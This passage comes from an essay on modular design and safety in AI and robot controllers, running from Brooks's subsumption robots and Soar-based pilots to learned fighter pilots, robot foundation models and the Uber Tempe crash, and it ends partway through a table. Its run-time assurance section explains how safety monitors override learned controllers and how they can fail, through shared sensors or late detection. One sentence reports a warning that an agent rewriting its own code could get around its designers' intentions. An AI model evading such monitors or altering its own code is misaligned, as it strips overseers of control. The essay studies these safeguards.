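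McDermott first planned to contain some faults by writing some rules to propose steps and others to check them and reject bad ones. He left out the checks after finding that the program, given enough knowledge at each step, could place components in an order that never required it to go back. This made the program simpler and faster, but it also left no internal check to catch mistakes when the program's knowledge was wrong.

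People outside the programs did the checking instead. DEC's plants assembled and tested the computers, so they would probably have found a missing cable. MYCIN could not give anyone a drug, and Buchanan and Shortliffe held that doctors must understand its advice well enough to take moral and legal responsibility for acting on it. Whether busy doctors would have caught bad advice is unknown, because only the ward test could have shown it. Still, being unable to give drugs limited what MYCIN could do to a patient, and that limit did not depend on its being built from rules. A hospital could put the same limit on a neural network by letting it recommend drugs but not order them.

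## Brooks's layered robots and the learned controllers that replaced them

MYCIN and XCON produced advice and plans, so a person could catch a mistake before it did any damage, but a robot's program drives the motors itself. In the mid-1980s Rodney Brooks, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began building such programs in layers. A simple bottom layer kept the robot from hitting things, and he meant it to keep working whatever happened in the layers above.

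### From a chain of stages to a stack of behaviours

Most robot builders of the time used a chain known as sense-plan-act, which Erann Gat of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory describes in *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998). A sensing system builds a model of the world from sensor readings, a planner uses the model and a goal to produce a plan, and an execution system carries the plan out. Information flows only one way. Planning is slow, so the world may change before the plan is ready, and if one step has an unexpected result, the robot carries out the remaining steps in a situation they weren't planned for. Gat reports that robot builders called this "running researcher syndrome" because somebody had to chase the robot and press its emergency stop.

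Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, objected to the chain for another reason. Its builders need a working version of every stage before the robot can do anything. If they later improve one stage, they must either keep its interfaces unchanged or change the neighbouring stages too.

Brooks divided the program by behaviour instead. His eight levels start with avoiding contact with objects, then add wandering, exploring distant places and building a map, and end with reasoning about how objects behave. Each layer connects sensors to motors and adds one level of ability to the layers below, so the robot works, in a limited way, as soon as the bottom layer is finished. When he published the design, he had completed the first two levels and part of the third.

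### How the layers worked

Brooks called this the subsumption architecture, because a higher layer can subsume, or take over, the role of a lower one. He built each layer from small modules, each a finite state machine, which is a program that is always in one of a few named states and changes state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. None of his modules needed more than 16 states. Wires carry messages from one module's output to another's input. An input holds only the latest message, so messages often get lost. The modules share no memory, whereas in XCON every rule could change the memory that all the others read.

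The bottom layer begins with a ring of 12 sonars, which measure distance by timing echoes. One module turns their readings into a map of nearby obstacles. Another treats each obstacle as pushing the robot away with a force that falls with the square of the distance, so an obstacle one metre away pushes four times as hard as one at two metres. It then adds up these forces. If the total is large enough, a module named Runaway sends a command to turn and drive away. A separate module, Collide, detects anything directly ahead and sends a halt signal to the module that drives the robot forward.

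Brooks debugged this layer thoroughly and then never altered it. With only this layer running, the robot found an empty space and stayed there until something approached. Two people could herd it through doors and between rows of disk drives.

The second layer picks a new direction about every ten seconds. Its Avoid module adds that direction to the push from the obstacles and sends out a compromise heading, which replaces Runaway's command through a mechanism called suppression. Suppression uses an extra wire joined to the input of a lower module. When a message arrives on that wire, it replaces the usual messages for a set time. Another mechanism, inhibition, uses an extra wire joined to a module's output to block its messages for a set time without replacing them. The third layer uses inhibition to stop the robot wandering off while it looks for somewhere to go.

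That third layer finds a distant open space and sends headings towards it. These headings go through Avoid, so the second layer still adjusts them to steer around obstacles. Because the robot may not follow the original heading, the third layer measures how far the wheels have turned and sends corrections.

Brooks describes a case in which the sonars were wrong and the exploring layer chose a goal on the far side of a wall. The layer kept sending headings towards the goal, so the robot drove at the wall. As it got closer, the repulsive force from the wall grew until it nearly cancelled the attractive force from the goal. Avoid ignores any combined force too small to produce a worthwhile movement, so it sent no command and the robot stopped short of the wall. After a few seconds, another module in the exploring layer detected that the robot was idle and started a search for a new goal, without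 any module having to determine that the old one was impossible.

### What the bottom layer guaranteed

Brooks based his claim of robustness on how suppression works. A higher layer can take control only by sending replacement messages. If it crashes or takes too long, the messages stop and the lower layers take over again, so the robot can do less but still behaves sensibly. In his first version, a single message could keep control of a wire for a long preset time. Brooks (1990) reports in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* that a later version cut this to two clock ticks, so a layer that went silent lost control within 0.08 seconds on most of his robots.

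The argument works for a layer that stops sending commands, but not for one that keeps sending bad commands, because those suppress the good ones. If a programming error made Avoid ignore obstacles and pass every heading through unchanged, Runaway would still compute correct escape commands, but none would reach the wheels.

Collide would still stop the robot, because Brooks had not connected any higher layer to the halt wire. He notes that this reflex kept working unchanged beneath the other layers. The higher layers could choose where the robot went but could not make it drive into something Collide had detected. This protection existed only because that connection was missing, and nothing in the subsumption architecture would have prevented a later programmer from adding it. Gat points out that the architecture had no mechanism to enforce, or even support, Brooks's way of layering behaviours.

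The layers also shared their sensors. Sound can bounce off a smooth wall at an angle and never return, and a sonar then reports open space. Collide, Runaway, Avoid and the stand-in goal finder that Brooks was using all depended on the same 12 sonars, so one bad reflection could mislead all of them together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Brooks's robot had no collisions in several hours of operation, which is encouraging but very little evidence by the standards of safety engineering. (Brooks adds that the moving obstacles had been careful to move slowly.)

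### A flight controller and a robot that collected cans

Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone tested the method on a flight controller in *Experiments with the Subsumption Architecture* (1991). In a passage that Gat quotes, they conclude that the method's main fault was too little modularity. The upper layers interfered with the internal workings of the lower ones, so nobody could design the layers independently. Even a small change to a low-level behaviour, or to the vehicle, meant redesigning the whole controller.

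The complaint follows from how the layers connect. Brooks let each new layer read data from inside the one below and insert its own messages there. This violates Parnas's principle of information hiding, because every internal wire that an upper layer uses becomes part of the lower layer's interface. Brooks could leave his bottom layer alone because it was already right for his robot, but Hartley and Pipitone had to change theirs. A rule against altering the bottom layer protects it from new errors, but it also rules out local repair where repair matters most.

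They also found that ranking behaviours as higher and lower was sometimes artificial, and that a low-level behaviour should sometimes override a high-level one. Subsumption normally gives priority to the higher level. This is a serious defect for flight, because a pilot's plan to hold a course should give way when the aircraft is about to stall.

Brooks's answer to the problem of tangled wires was to use fewer of them. His group's robot Herbert wandered around MIT's offices collecting empty soda cans. Jonathan Connell, who programmed it, reports in *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature* (1989) that it ran more than 40 behaviours on 24 processors. Brooks writes that these behaviours sent no messages to one another. Each read the sensors and sent commands to a network that selected which commands reached the motors.

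The behaviours coordinated through their physical effects. When the robot had lined itself up with a can, its wheels stopped, and the arm's behaviours detected this and started searching without any signal that a can was there. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. This made the robot flexible enough that a person could hand it a can. But the wheels could also stop when no can was in reach, and this would presumably have started the arm too, much as the Mars Polar Lander's software probably registered the unfolding of its legs as a landing.

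Hartley and Pipitone tried communicating through the world and seldom found it useful, because very similar situations could require different actions in different contexts. An aircraft descending through 100 metres may be landing normally or about to crash, and its altimeter gives the same reading in both cases. Some part of the controller has to store which manoeuvre is under way.

Herbert was unreliable. Gat could find no record that it had ever completed a whole can-collecting run without a mistake, and he wrote that no later subsumption robot had matched its abilities. Gat was not neutral, since he had designed a rival architecture, but Brooks's own account doesn't contradict him. It describes Herbert's separate skills but gives no success rate for the whole task. Brooks also concedes that combined behaviours were not guaranteed in advance to do what the designer wanted, and he lists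 combining more than a dozen of them as an unsolved problem, while Herbert had over three times that many.

Brooks's layers had syntactic modularity in one direction, since he could add a layer on top without rewriting those below, but they did not have semantic modularity. By 1990 his group had a new programming language in which one behaviour could no longer interfere with the internal workings of another, which suggests that he had come to agree with his critics about part of the problem.

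### Three layers and the duty to notice failure

The robots Tooth and Rocky III still had layers, but a higher layer gave the lower one input or advice instead of overriding its results. Tooth, completed in 1989, had two small processors with about 2,000 bytes of memory each. It found foam coffee cups, picked them up and carried them to a light bulb that served as a beacon. Rocky III did a similar job outdoors. Gat reports that both ran dozens of trials without failing. He admits that Herbert had a much harder task, using a laser to find cans, so the comparison doesn't prove that giving advice is better than overriding.

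Tooth could do only the task written into its program. Around 1990 at least three groups solved this problem independently with nearly the same design, which has three layers:

- The controller runs fast loops from sensors to motors, such as following a wall, and keeps almost no memory.
- The sequencer chooses which of these loops should run at each moment, using a record of what has happened so far.
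- The deliberator does slow work such as planning a route, which requires predictions about the future.

Gat thinks this treatment of memory explains why there are three layers. Stored information can become false while the robot is acting on it, so the fastest layer should hold as little as possible, and what it holds should expire quickly. *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents* (Bonasso, Firby and colleagues, 1997) describes eight years of work on a three-layer design called 3T.

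Gat's most useful rule for safety is that the parts of the controller should "fail cognizantly". He argues that nobody can write robot software that never fails, but a programmer can try to write software that always detects its own failures, so that the layers above can respond. Under this rule, an obstacle detector blinded by fog would have to report that it could not detect obstacles, which an ordinary contract does not require.

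His robot Alfred had several checks of this kind. While Alfred followed a wall, its program rejected any sonar reading much longer than the last known distance to the wall, since the sound had probably bounced away or the robot had passed an open door. The program then steered Alfred back to the last heading that had given a good reading. If Alfred travelled two metres without another good reading, it stopped. The program also monitored the current in the motors, which rises when the robot pushes against something, so it could detect a collision that the sonars had missed. Brooks's first robot had no such independent check.

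A separate safety routine ran all the time, stopping Alfred when an obstacle was very close and slowing it when one was further off. One detection was enough to slow the robot, but it returned to full speed only after several clear readings in a row, so occasional missed echoes did little harm. At a robot contest in 1993, Alfred was the only entrant to finish a task that involved working out its position in a maze and delivering coffee. It had no sensor that could recognise the coffeepot, so people told it when it was near. One person wrote all the contest-specific code in three days.

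The boundaries between these layers were conventions. Gat had designed a language to enforce the rules for the controller, but it also got in the way of legitimate programs, so he went back to ordinary languages and "a little self-discipline". Under the scheme, backing away after a collision belonged in the sequencer, but Gat put it in the controller because the strain on the motors had to end quickly. That was probably the right decision for the robot, and it shows that the diagram alone could guarantee little.

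### Training vision and movement together

Three-layer robots depended on a library of skills that people wrote by hand. This was manageable for simple skills like following walls, and Alfred's basic behaviours took fewer than 200 lines of code. Handling objects is much harder to program because the robot has to combine what it sees with readings from its joints, and people cannot easily write down how they do this themselves. Gat acknowledged that his architecture largely ignored learning and processing sensor data.

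Researchers could have kept the division and trained each part separately, with a vision module to locate the object and a control module to move the arm. In *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, Levine, Finn and colleagues (2016) compared this arrangement with training both parts together. Their network took a camera image and the robot's joint positions and produced commands for the arm's motors. They trained it on four tasks: hanging a coat hanger on a rack, fitting a block into a shape-sorting cube, hooking a toy hammer under a nail and screwing a cap on a bottle.

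They tested the joint version against two versions whose vision layers they had first trained to locate the object and then left fixed. One passed the control layers its estimate of the object's position, and the other passed them a set of points the vision layers had picked out in the image. The table gives the success rates with the objects in the positions used for training.

| Task (number of trials) | Vision and control trained together | Separate vision, passing on image points | Separate vision, passing on an estimated position |
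|---|---|---|---|
| Coat hanger (18) | 100% | 89% | 56% |
| Shape-sorting cube (27) | 96% | 70% | 0% |
| Toy hammer (45) | 91% | 62% | 9% |
| Bottle cap (27) | 89% | 56% | Not tested |

The most readable interface, an estimated position, performed worst. An engineer can check the estimate with a ruler, but a block fits its hole so tightly that a small error makes it miss. The image points are harder to interpret but worked better. Joint training worked best, though it left nobody able to say exactly what the vision layers were supposed to deliver. This is unusually direct evidence that requiring a readable intermediate result can reduce performance.

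The size of that disadvantage reflects the technology of 2016. The network had only about 92,000 adjustable numbers, and a modern vision system would estimate the positions far better. Joint training also did not guarantee robustness. When the experimenters put unfamiliar objects in view, the jointly trained network's success with the bottle cap fell to 25 trials out of 40, although the version that passed on image points succeeded in only 11.

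Sutton's explanation fits this case better than it fits expert systems, because a learned method beat a designed interface at the same task. Brooks's reply also fits, because people had moved much of the structure from the robot into its training. Levine and colleagues started their joint network from vision layers already trained to locate objects, and their training method used the object's true position, which the finished network had to infer from the image.

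### Robot foundation models

Since then companies have trained much larger networks on many tasks and sometimes many kinds of robot. Networks of this kind that others can adapt to new jobs are called robot foundation models. Most are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They replaced hand-written skills, but many again separate slow planning from fast movement.

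Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world* (2025) describes a model that plans the task, using tools such as web search, and gives instructions in ordinary language to a second model, which turns them into movement. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) and Figure's *Helix* (2025), both for humanoid robots, also pair a slow model with a fast one, but the models in each pair exchange lists of numbers, and each company trained its two models together. In *π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence uses a single model that first writes the next small step, such as picking up a plate, and then produces the movements for it.

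| Model | Slower part | Faster part | What passes between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics 1.5 | Plans and calls tools | Turns instructions into movements | Ordinary language |
| GR00T N1 | Interprets images and instructions, 10 times a second | Produces movements, 120 times a second | Learned numbers |
| Helix | Interprets images and instructions, 7 to 9 times a second | Produces movements, 200 times a second | Learned numbers |
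| π0.5 | Writes the next step | Produces movements, within the same model | A short phrase |

The split exists because a large model is too slow to correct a moving hand, just as Gat's planners were too slow to steer around a chair. But a division made for speed may not provide any of the six safety properties. No inspector can read the numbers that pass between the halves of Helix, and because the halves were trained together, an engineer cannot expect to replace one with a different model and have the other still work. Gemini Robotics 1.5 and π0.5 are easier to inspect because anyone can read the instruction and see whether the plan or the movement went wrong. Instructions in words are still imprecise, though. "Put the knife on the table" does not specify which way the blade should point or how close a person's hand may be.

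The models differ more in the layers beneath them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) explains that engineers can connect its reasoning model to conventional safety controllers, specific to each robot, that avoid collisions, limit contact forces and keep the machine stable. These controllers are the modern equivalent of Brooks's halt reflex and of the run-time assurance used in aircraft. The announcement of version 1.5 also describes the model triggering such systems when needed. A safeguard that ran only when the model triggered it would be much weaker than one that runs all the time, because a model that fails to detect a person will not trigger collision avoidance.

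Physical Intelligence left the safeguard out of its experiments. The model in *π0.5* sends target positions and speeds to simple controllers that only track them, with no separate collision detection. In Brooks's terms, the upper layer controls the wheels and there is no Collide module. This may be acceptable for research robots with someone standing by, but nothing in the software except the model prevents a collision.

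Figure has gone further in replacing the lowest layer of control. *Introducing Helix 02* (2026) reports that a learned network, running 1,000 times a second, now handles balance and whole-body movement in place of 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Balance is both an ability and a safety function, and a robot with a learned controller may well fall less often. But stopping was nearly always safe for Brooks's wheeled robot, while a walking robot that cuts power to its motors falls, possibly onto someone. Its safe response to trouble therefore depends on the same learned network that may be causing the trouble.

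Even an ideal bottom layer can prevent only the harms it can detect from sensor measurements such as speed, distance or force. It will stop a robot arm from striking a person, but it will let the arm gently pour bleach into a bucket of ammonia. Google DeepMind uses a set of questions called ASIMOV to test whether its models recognise instructions and situations that are unsafe in this way. Protection against these harms is itself learned, with no simple reflex below it.

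## Rule-based simulated pilots and the learned pilots that followed

Brooks divided a robot's program by behaviour and Gat divided it by speed. Other researchers developed cognitive architectures, which divide a program by mental function, with separate parts for short-term memory, long-term memory, choosing and learning. These parts stay the same for every task, and programmers add only the knowledge each task requires. In the 1990s the US military used one such architecture, Soar, to fly simulated fighters. Since 2020 neural networks have beaten a human pilot in a simulator and flown a real jet, with most of the safeguards around the network rather than inside it.

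### How Soar makes a choice

John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed Soar in the early 1980s. As Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, explains, a working memory holds the program's current perceptions, goals and partial results. Soar's know-how consists of if-then rules, as MYCIN's did, but no single rule decides what to do. The rules contribute to a choice among operators, which are possible actions such as turning left or intercepting an aircraft. The program repeats the same cycle many times:

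1. Soar copies new sensor data into working memory.
2. Some rules propose operators that suit the situation, and others add preferences, for instance that one operator is better than another or that a third is unacceptable.
3. When no more rules fire, a fixed procedure weighs the preferences and selects one operator.
4. Further rules carry out that operator by changing working memory or sending a command to the outside world.

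In XCON, a new rule could stop an older one from firing. Soar lets every matching rule fire, so a disagreement between two rules shows up in their preferences. But a new preference can change which operator Soar selects, so the effect of a rule still depends on the others.

Soar reaches an impasse when its rules propose no operator, propose several without settling which is best, or select one that no rule can carry out. It then opens a subgoal to resolve the impasse and works on it with the same cycle, perhaps by planning or searching its memory. This comes close to Gat's rule that software should detect its own failures, but Soar detects only missing or conflicting knowledge. If a wrong rule proposes one bad operator and nothing opposes it, no impasse occurs.

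Soar learns from impasses by chunking, which *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) describes as acquiring rules from goal-based experience. When a subgoal produces a result, Soar traces which facts in the original situation the result depended on. It then stores a new rule linking those facts to the result, so that the same impasse need not occur again. People can read the new rule, but nobody wrote it or reviewed it before it took effect.

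ACT-R, the other long-established architecture, is used mainly to model human thinking. How quickly it retrieves a memory depends on how active that memory is, and it chooses among competing rules by how useful they have been.

### One decision by a simulated pilot

TacAir-Soar was a simulated military pilot that teams at the University of Michigan and the University of Southern California built in Soar. In *Intelligent Automated Agents for Flight Training Simulators*, Jones, Tambe and colleagues (1993) rejected an ordinary expert system because it would need a rule for every contingency. They also wanted the program to contain the reasons behind its tactics, a kind of knowledge that MYCIN's rules had left out. In one intercept tactic, for example, the fighter flies well to the side of the enemy's path so that it has room to turn in behind the enemy if its first missiles miss.

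Suppose a fighter patrolling near its airfield detects two hostile aircraft approaching. Its current operator is to carry out the mission. No single command can do that, so Soar opens a subgoal and selects "intercept". Intercepting also needs a subgoal, in which Soar selects "use a missile". The fighter is not yet in a firing position, so the next operator is to reach one, and the operator below that is to get about 10 kilometres to the side of the enemy's path. The last operator is to turn, which sends a new heading to the aircraft.

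Once the fighter has enough separation, Soar drops the operator for gaining separation, along with the subgoal beneath it, and selects an operator for maintaining separation. If the enemy turns first, rules at every level can respond. Observers could follow this because a window beside the map listed each pilot's active goals by name.

The pilot controlled its aircraft through an interface with 26 types of command. The simulated aircraft would not perform a manoeuvre whose forces a human pilot couldn't withstand, whatever commands the rules produced. This limit on the pilot's authority came from the interface rather than from Soar.

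The separation between tasks was weaker. Soar allowed only one stack of goals, so a pilot that had to interpret an enemy's manoeuvre while getting into position had to put one task below the other in the stack. Soar treated each goal as dependent on those above it, so a change higher up deleted the lower task even though the two were unrelated. The programmers coped by keeping the lower tasks very short, usually a single decision.

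The pilots also shared computers. The simulation program called each one in turn and waited for it to return control, so a pilot stuck in a loop would have halted the others on that machine. The team limited each pilot to one decision per turn, which reduced this risk but did not eliminate it.

Jones, Tambe and colleagues expected that if an aircraft received a better radar, programmers would update only TacAir-Soar's radar knowledge, and the simulated pilot's tactics would adjust automatically. They welcomed the possibility that new low-level knowledge could produce "subtle (or possibly dramatic) changes in behavior". This is convenient for a programmer, but a safety engineer would have to retest the whole pilot after a change to the radar rules. Like MYCIN, TacAir-Soar had syntactic modularity without semantic modularity, meaning that programmers could edit rules separately, but an edit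 could change behavior elsewhere in the system.

### What the rules achieved and what they cost

The largest test was the Synthetic Theater of War exercise in 1997, which ran continuously for 48 hours. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) reports that TacAir-Soar flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft in the exercise. It flew over 95% of the 722 sorties the organisers assigned it. This result is good evidence that the program could run for a long time and carry out orders, but it doesn't measure how well the pilots fought.

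The following year TacAir-Soar flew more than 200 sorties alongside Air Force trainees in simulators. Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison, in *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises*, report that it shot down more aircraft than the trainees did in the first two days. That was partly bad news, because its aircraft were supposed to be attacking ground targets and had to fight off enemies that the trainees should have stopped. By the end of the week the trainees were protecting them well enough that they nearly always reached their targets. (Nielsen had co-founded the company that was adapting TacAir-Soar for military use.)

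In another demonstration, a human pilot led a TacAir-Soar wingman, which drifted out of sight. When he ordered it to turn, it asked him to authenticate himself and held its course until he gave the right code. Its programmers had encoded this check as part of its procedures.

By 1995 the program had about 1,700 rules, which had taken the team roughly two years, including the time to learn the subject and build the supporting software. It eventually had about 5,200, not far short of XCON's 6,200. Van Lent and Laird explain in *Learning by Observation in a Complex Domain* that such work is slow because an expert has to describe the task to a programmer, who then turns the description into rules. Some skills, such as handling an aircraft's controls, are hard or even impossible for an expert to describe.

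### Asking the pilot for its reasons

Military pilots normally explain their decisions after a mission, and instructors could question TacAir-Soar in the same way. *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, the addition that answered their questions. Users chose a type of question from a menu and pointed to an event or statement. They could ask for a summary of the mission or the reasons for an action or a belief about the situation. In one example, a user asks why the simulated pilot started using its weapons. Debrief lists the facts behind the decision and adds that under slightly different circumstances the pilot would have flown closer first. The user then asks why the pilot thought it had permission to fire. Debrief replies that the pilot knew the aircraft was hostile, had identified it electronically and had received confirmation from a radar plane.

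MYCIN explained its conclusions by printing the rules it had used. Johnson thought such printouts contained too much programming detail, and a typical TacAir-Soar run fired more than 6,000 rules. Soar programs also cannot inspect their own rules. Debrief recalled the situation in which the pilot had made a decision and reran the decision, disconnected from the simulator. It then removed facts from the situation one at a time. If the pilot chose differently without a fact, that fact was a reason for the original choice. Explaining the weapons decision took seven reruns.

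The method tests what caused a decision and doesn't need readable rules, so engineers could in principle use it on a neural network too. But removing facts one at a time can miss reasons. If either a radar contact or a radio report would have been enough to convince the pilot, removing only one doesn't change the decision, so neither looks important. Programmers also had to specify in advance which facts Debrief should record.

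Knowing why a simulated pilot acted doesn't show whether it acted correctly, so TacAir-Soar's developers linked its rules to the military doctrine and expert interviews they were based on, as Nielsen and colleagues report. Specialists who reviewed the program still wanted to know what information the pilot had when it made a decision, so the developers added a display showing this.

### Pilots that learned to fly

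One early way to avoid the work of writing rules was to copy an expert's actions. van Lent and Laird describe a 1992 experiment in which Claude Sammut and colleagues recorded a person flying the same route 30 times in a simulator. They tried to learn how to fly the whole route at once and failed, so they divided it into seven stages, such as take-off, and learned a separate decision tree for each of the four controls in each stage. The resulting 28 trees flew the route, including the landing, more smoothly than the person had. But they worked only for that route and aircraft, and people had to divide the route into stages.

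By 2020 researchers could use reinforcement learning to train a network over billions of simulated steps. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held its AlphaDogfight trials that August. Eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16s in close combat with guns only. One team came from Soar Technology, the company Nielsen had co-founded. The winning program, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0.

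The contest favoured the programs in some ways. The simulator gave them the opponent's exact position and speed, which a real pilot has to estimate. Heron's program also made head-on gun attacks at close range, which safety rules forbid in training flights. Even so, five straight wins showed that a learned pilot could outfly an expert at this task.

AlphaDogfight tested close-in flying. The older TacAir-Soar specialised in long-range combat, where pilots have more time to think and must follow orders, exchange messages and identify targets. Nobody tested the two kinds of pilot against each other on a whole mission. Sutton's account of the retreat fits close-in flying, which experts find hardest to put into words, but AlphaDogfight provides no evidence about the rest of the job. Lockheed Martin's entry, which came second, also kept some structure. Its engineers trained separate networks for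 different styles of fighting and another to choose among them.

### From the simulator to a real aircraft

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme put learned pilots into the X-62A, an F-16 that the Air Force had modified to test unfamiliar flight controls. They first flew it in December 2022, and the programme's managers found some important differences between real flight and the simulator. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16, but DARPA did not publish who won. The teams began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose encounters, in which the aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other at a closing speed of around 1,900 km/h.

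Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off, but DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights. The aircraft's own computers also monitored flight limits and could disconnect an experimental controller that crossed them. Over 21 test flights, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Conventional certification could not have kept up with that. The separate limits and the safety pilots probably made it acceptable to fly software that changed so fast.

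The unused switch is weak evidence that the learned pilots were safe, because there were so few flights. The evidence would be stronger if DARPA had also published how close the learned pilots came to each limit.

### How run-time assurance works

The X-62A's protection is based on run-time assurance. The best-known form is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. In Simplex, a complex controller performs the task, a simple safety controller can keep the machine out of danger, and a monitor selects which controller's commands reach the machine. Engineers have to verify the safety controller and the monitor, but not the complex controller.

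1. Engineers define the unsafe states, such as flying less than 300 metres above the ground.
2. They work out the recoverable states, from which the safety controller can still avoid every unsafe one.
3. While the machine runs, the monitor repeatedly measures its state and calculates where the complex controller could take it before the next check.
4. If that could be outside the recoverable states, the monitor switches to the safety controller.
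5. The complex controller gets control back only when the machine is well inside the recoverable states again.

Suppose an aircraft is diving at 200 metres per second. Its safety controller takes half a second to respond and then accelerates it upward at a steady 40 metres per second squared. The aircraft loses 200 × 0.5 = 100 metres before the pull-up begins and 200² ÷ (2 × 40) = 500 metres during it. To keep the aircraft above 300 metres, the monitor must switch to the safety controller at 900 metres, plus a margin for whatever the complex controller could do between checks. At 300 metres per second, a dive 50% faster, the aircraft would lose 1,275 metres, which is more than twice as much.

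This calculation doesn't depend on why the aircraft is diving, so a bad network, a programming error and a deliberate attack all lead to the same switch. Since 2014, F-16s have carried a system of this kind that treats the human pilot as the untrusted controller. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. It has saved more than a dozen pilots, some of whom had passed out.

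The guarantee depends first on the monitor detecting the danger in time. If it overestimates the height by 100 metres, the aircraft in the example bottoms out at 200 metres instead of 300. A monitor that shares a sensor with the network can fail at the same time as the network, as the layers of Brooks's robot could when a sonar echo went astray.

The fallback must also be safe from every state in which it might take over. Pulling up protects an aircraft from the ground but could send it into another aircraft above. In a dogfight, whether a manoeuvre avoids a collision depends partly on what the opponent does, so engineers need either a rule that both aircraft follow or a much larger margin. Every command the complex controller sends to the controls must pass through the monitor.

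The X-62A had a person as its final fallback, but newer aircraft are removing that person. In 2025 the US Air Force began flying two uncrewed fighter prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. In February 2026 it reported that it was putting mission software from Collins Aerospace on the YFQ-42A and from Shield AI, which had bought Heron Systems, on the YFQ-44A. Both aircraft use an interface that the government owns, so that it can replace the mission software without redesigning the aircraft. The Air Force wanted to separate the software from the aircraft mainly to avoid depending on one supplier. The separation also gives engineers a place to put a monitor, but a remote operator may lose the radio link, so the aircraft needs an automatic fallback that is safe without an operator.

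| Property | TacAir-Soar | Learned pilots on the X-62A |
|---|---|---|
| Readable intermediate results | Strong: active goals appear by name | Weak: no designed steps between flight data and commands |
| Part-by-part testing | Weak: new radar rules can change tactics | Weak for the network, good for the monitor |
| Fault containment | Weak: one stuck pilot can halt others | Good for faults that cross a monitored limit |
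| Local repair | Partial: rules are easy to edit, but the whole pilot needs retesting | Weak: retraining can change any behaviour |
| Limited authority | Strong: the interface restricts commands | Strong: flight limits and a safety pilot |
| Traceable failure | Strong: Debrief can rerun a decision | Partial: engineers can replay a flight, but no rule is there to find |

### What language agents took from cognitive architectures

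Researchers have since applied cognitive architectures to language agents, in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools. A conventional program around the model, known as a scaffold, supplies its instructions, memory and tools. In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), Theodore Sumers, Shunyu Yao and colleagues proposed a general plan for such agents, usually called CoALA. Like Soar, CoALA has a working memory, separate long-term memories for events, facts and skills, and a decision cycle that proposes actions, evaluates them and selects one.

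The language model replaces most of the rules, which saves the years of work that a system like TacAir-Soar took. But people can then read only the skills in the scaffold's code, not those in the model's weights. Sumers and colleagues warn that letting an agent rewrite its own code is much riskier than letting it add facts or events to memory, because the agent could introduce errors or get around its designers' intentions.

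Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, compare ten older architectures with eight general agent systems and 42 more specialised ones. They look past labels such as "memory" and "planning" to ask what triggers each mechanism, what it changes and whether the result affects later behaviour. Language agents, they conclude, have taken over much of the older designs' basic machinery, but their control mechanisms are uneven. Many individual mechanisms exist somewhere. One robot system, KnowNo, asks a person for help when it is uncertain, for example. Fan and Lan found five combinations missing from the systems they examined:

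- memory retrieval that takes account of both how long a memory takes to reach and how useful it is for the next action, as in ACT-R;
- impasses of distinct types, each handled in an isolated subproblem whose solution becomes a reusable procedure, as in Soar;
- a small shared workspace in which pieces of information compete for attention, with the winner sent to every other part and the outcome affecting what gets in next time;
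- intentions that persist until a stated condition calls for reconsidering them, with control over which method the agent is using;
- estimates of uncertainty that determine how much computing effort to spend and when to interrupt or stop.

They propose experiments to test whether adding these would make agents more reliable, but don't claim that it would. A second person still needs to independently check their grading of the systems.

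Soar's impasse is probably the most useful safety feature lost in the move to learned pilots. When no rule applies, Soar proposes no operator, so the rest of the program can detect the gap in its knowledge. A language model can produce a plausible next action with or without the relevant knowledge. Designers therefore have to build a separate test for missing knowledge, and that test can also be wrong.

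## Self-driving cars from separate stages to a single network

The X-62A's learned pilots flew with a safety pilot aboard, but thousands of self-driving cars now have nobody at the wheel. Self-driving cars also travel among people who never agreed to take part in a test. Developers first built the driving software as a chain of separate stages, which made its decisions fairly easy to inspect. Most have since merged some or all of the stages into large networks. A fatal crash in 2018 shows how much the separate stages helped investigators, but the connection between two of them also helped cause the death.

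### Perception, prediction, planning and control

Perception turns sensor data into a list of nearby objects, each with a position, a speed and a label such as "pedestrian". Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and speed that avoid those positions, and control turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. The old sense-plan-act robots followed the same order, but a car repeats the cycle many times a second, so its plans have less time to go out of date.

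Uber's test cars in Arizona, which were modified Volvos, worked this way. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a crash investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes their software in detail. The perception stage combined data from eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other".

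The prediction stage gave most labelled objects a goal, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in traffic. It then combined the goal with the object's tracking history, meaning its past locations. Objects labelled "other" got no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk also got no goal, but the software could still predict that they would cross if it kept detecting them as pedestrians and measuring their speed.

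### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe where there was no crosswalk. An Uber test car was approaching in the right-hand lane at about 72 km/h (45 mph) under software control. Its sensors tracked her continuously from 5.6 seconds before the impact.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
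| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary, outside the car's path | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path | None |
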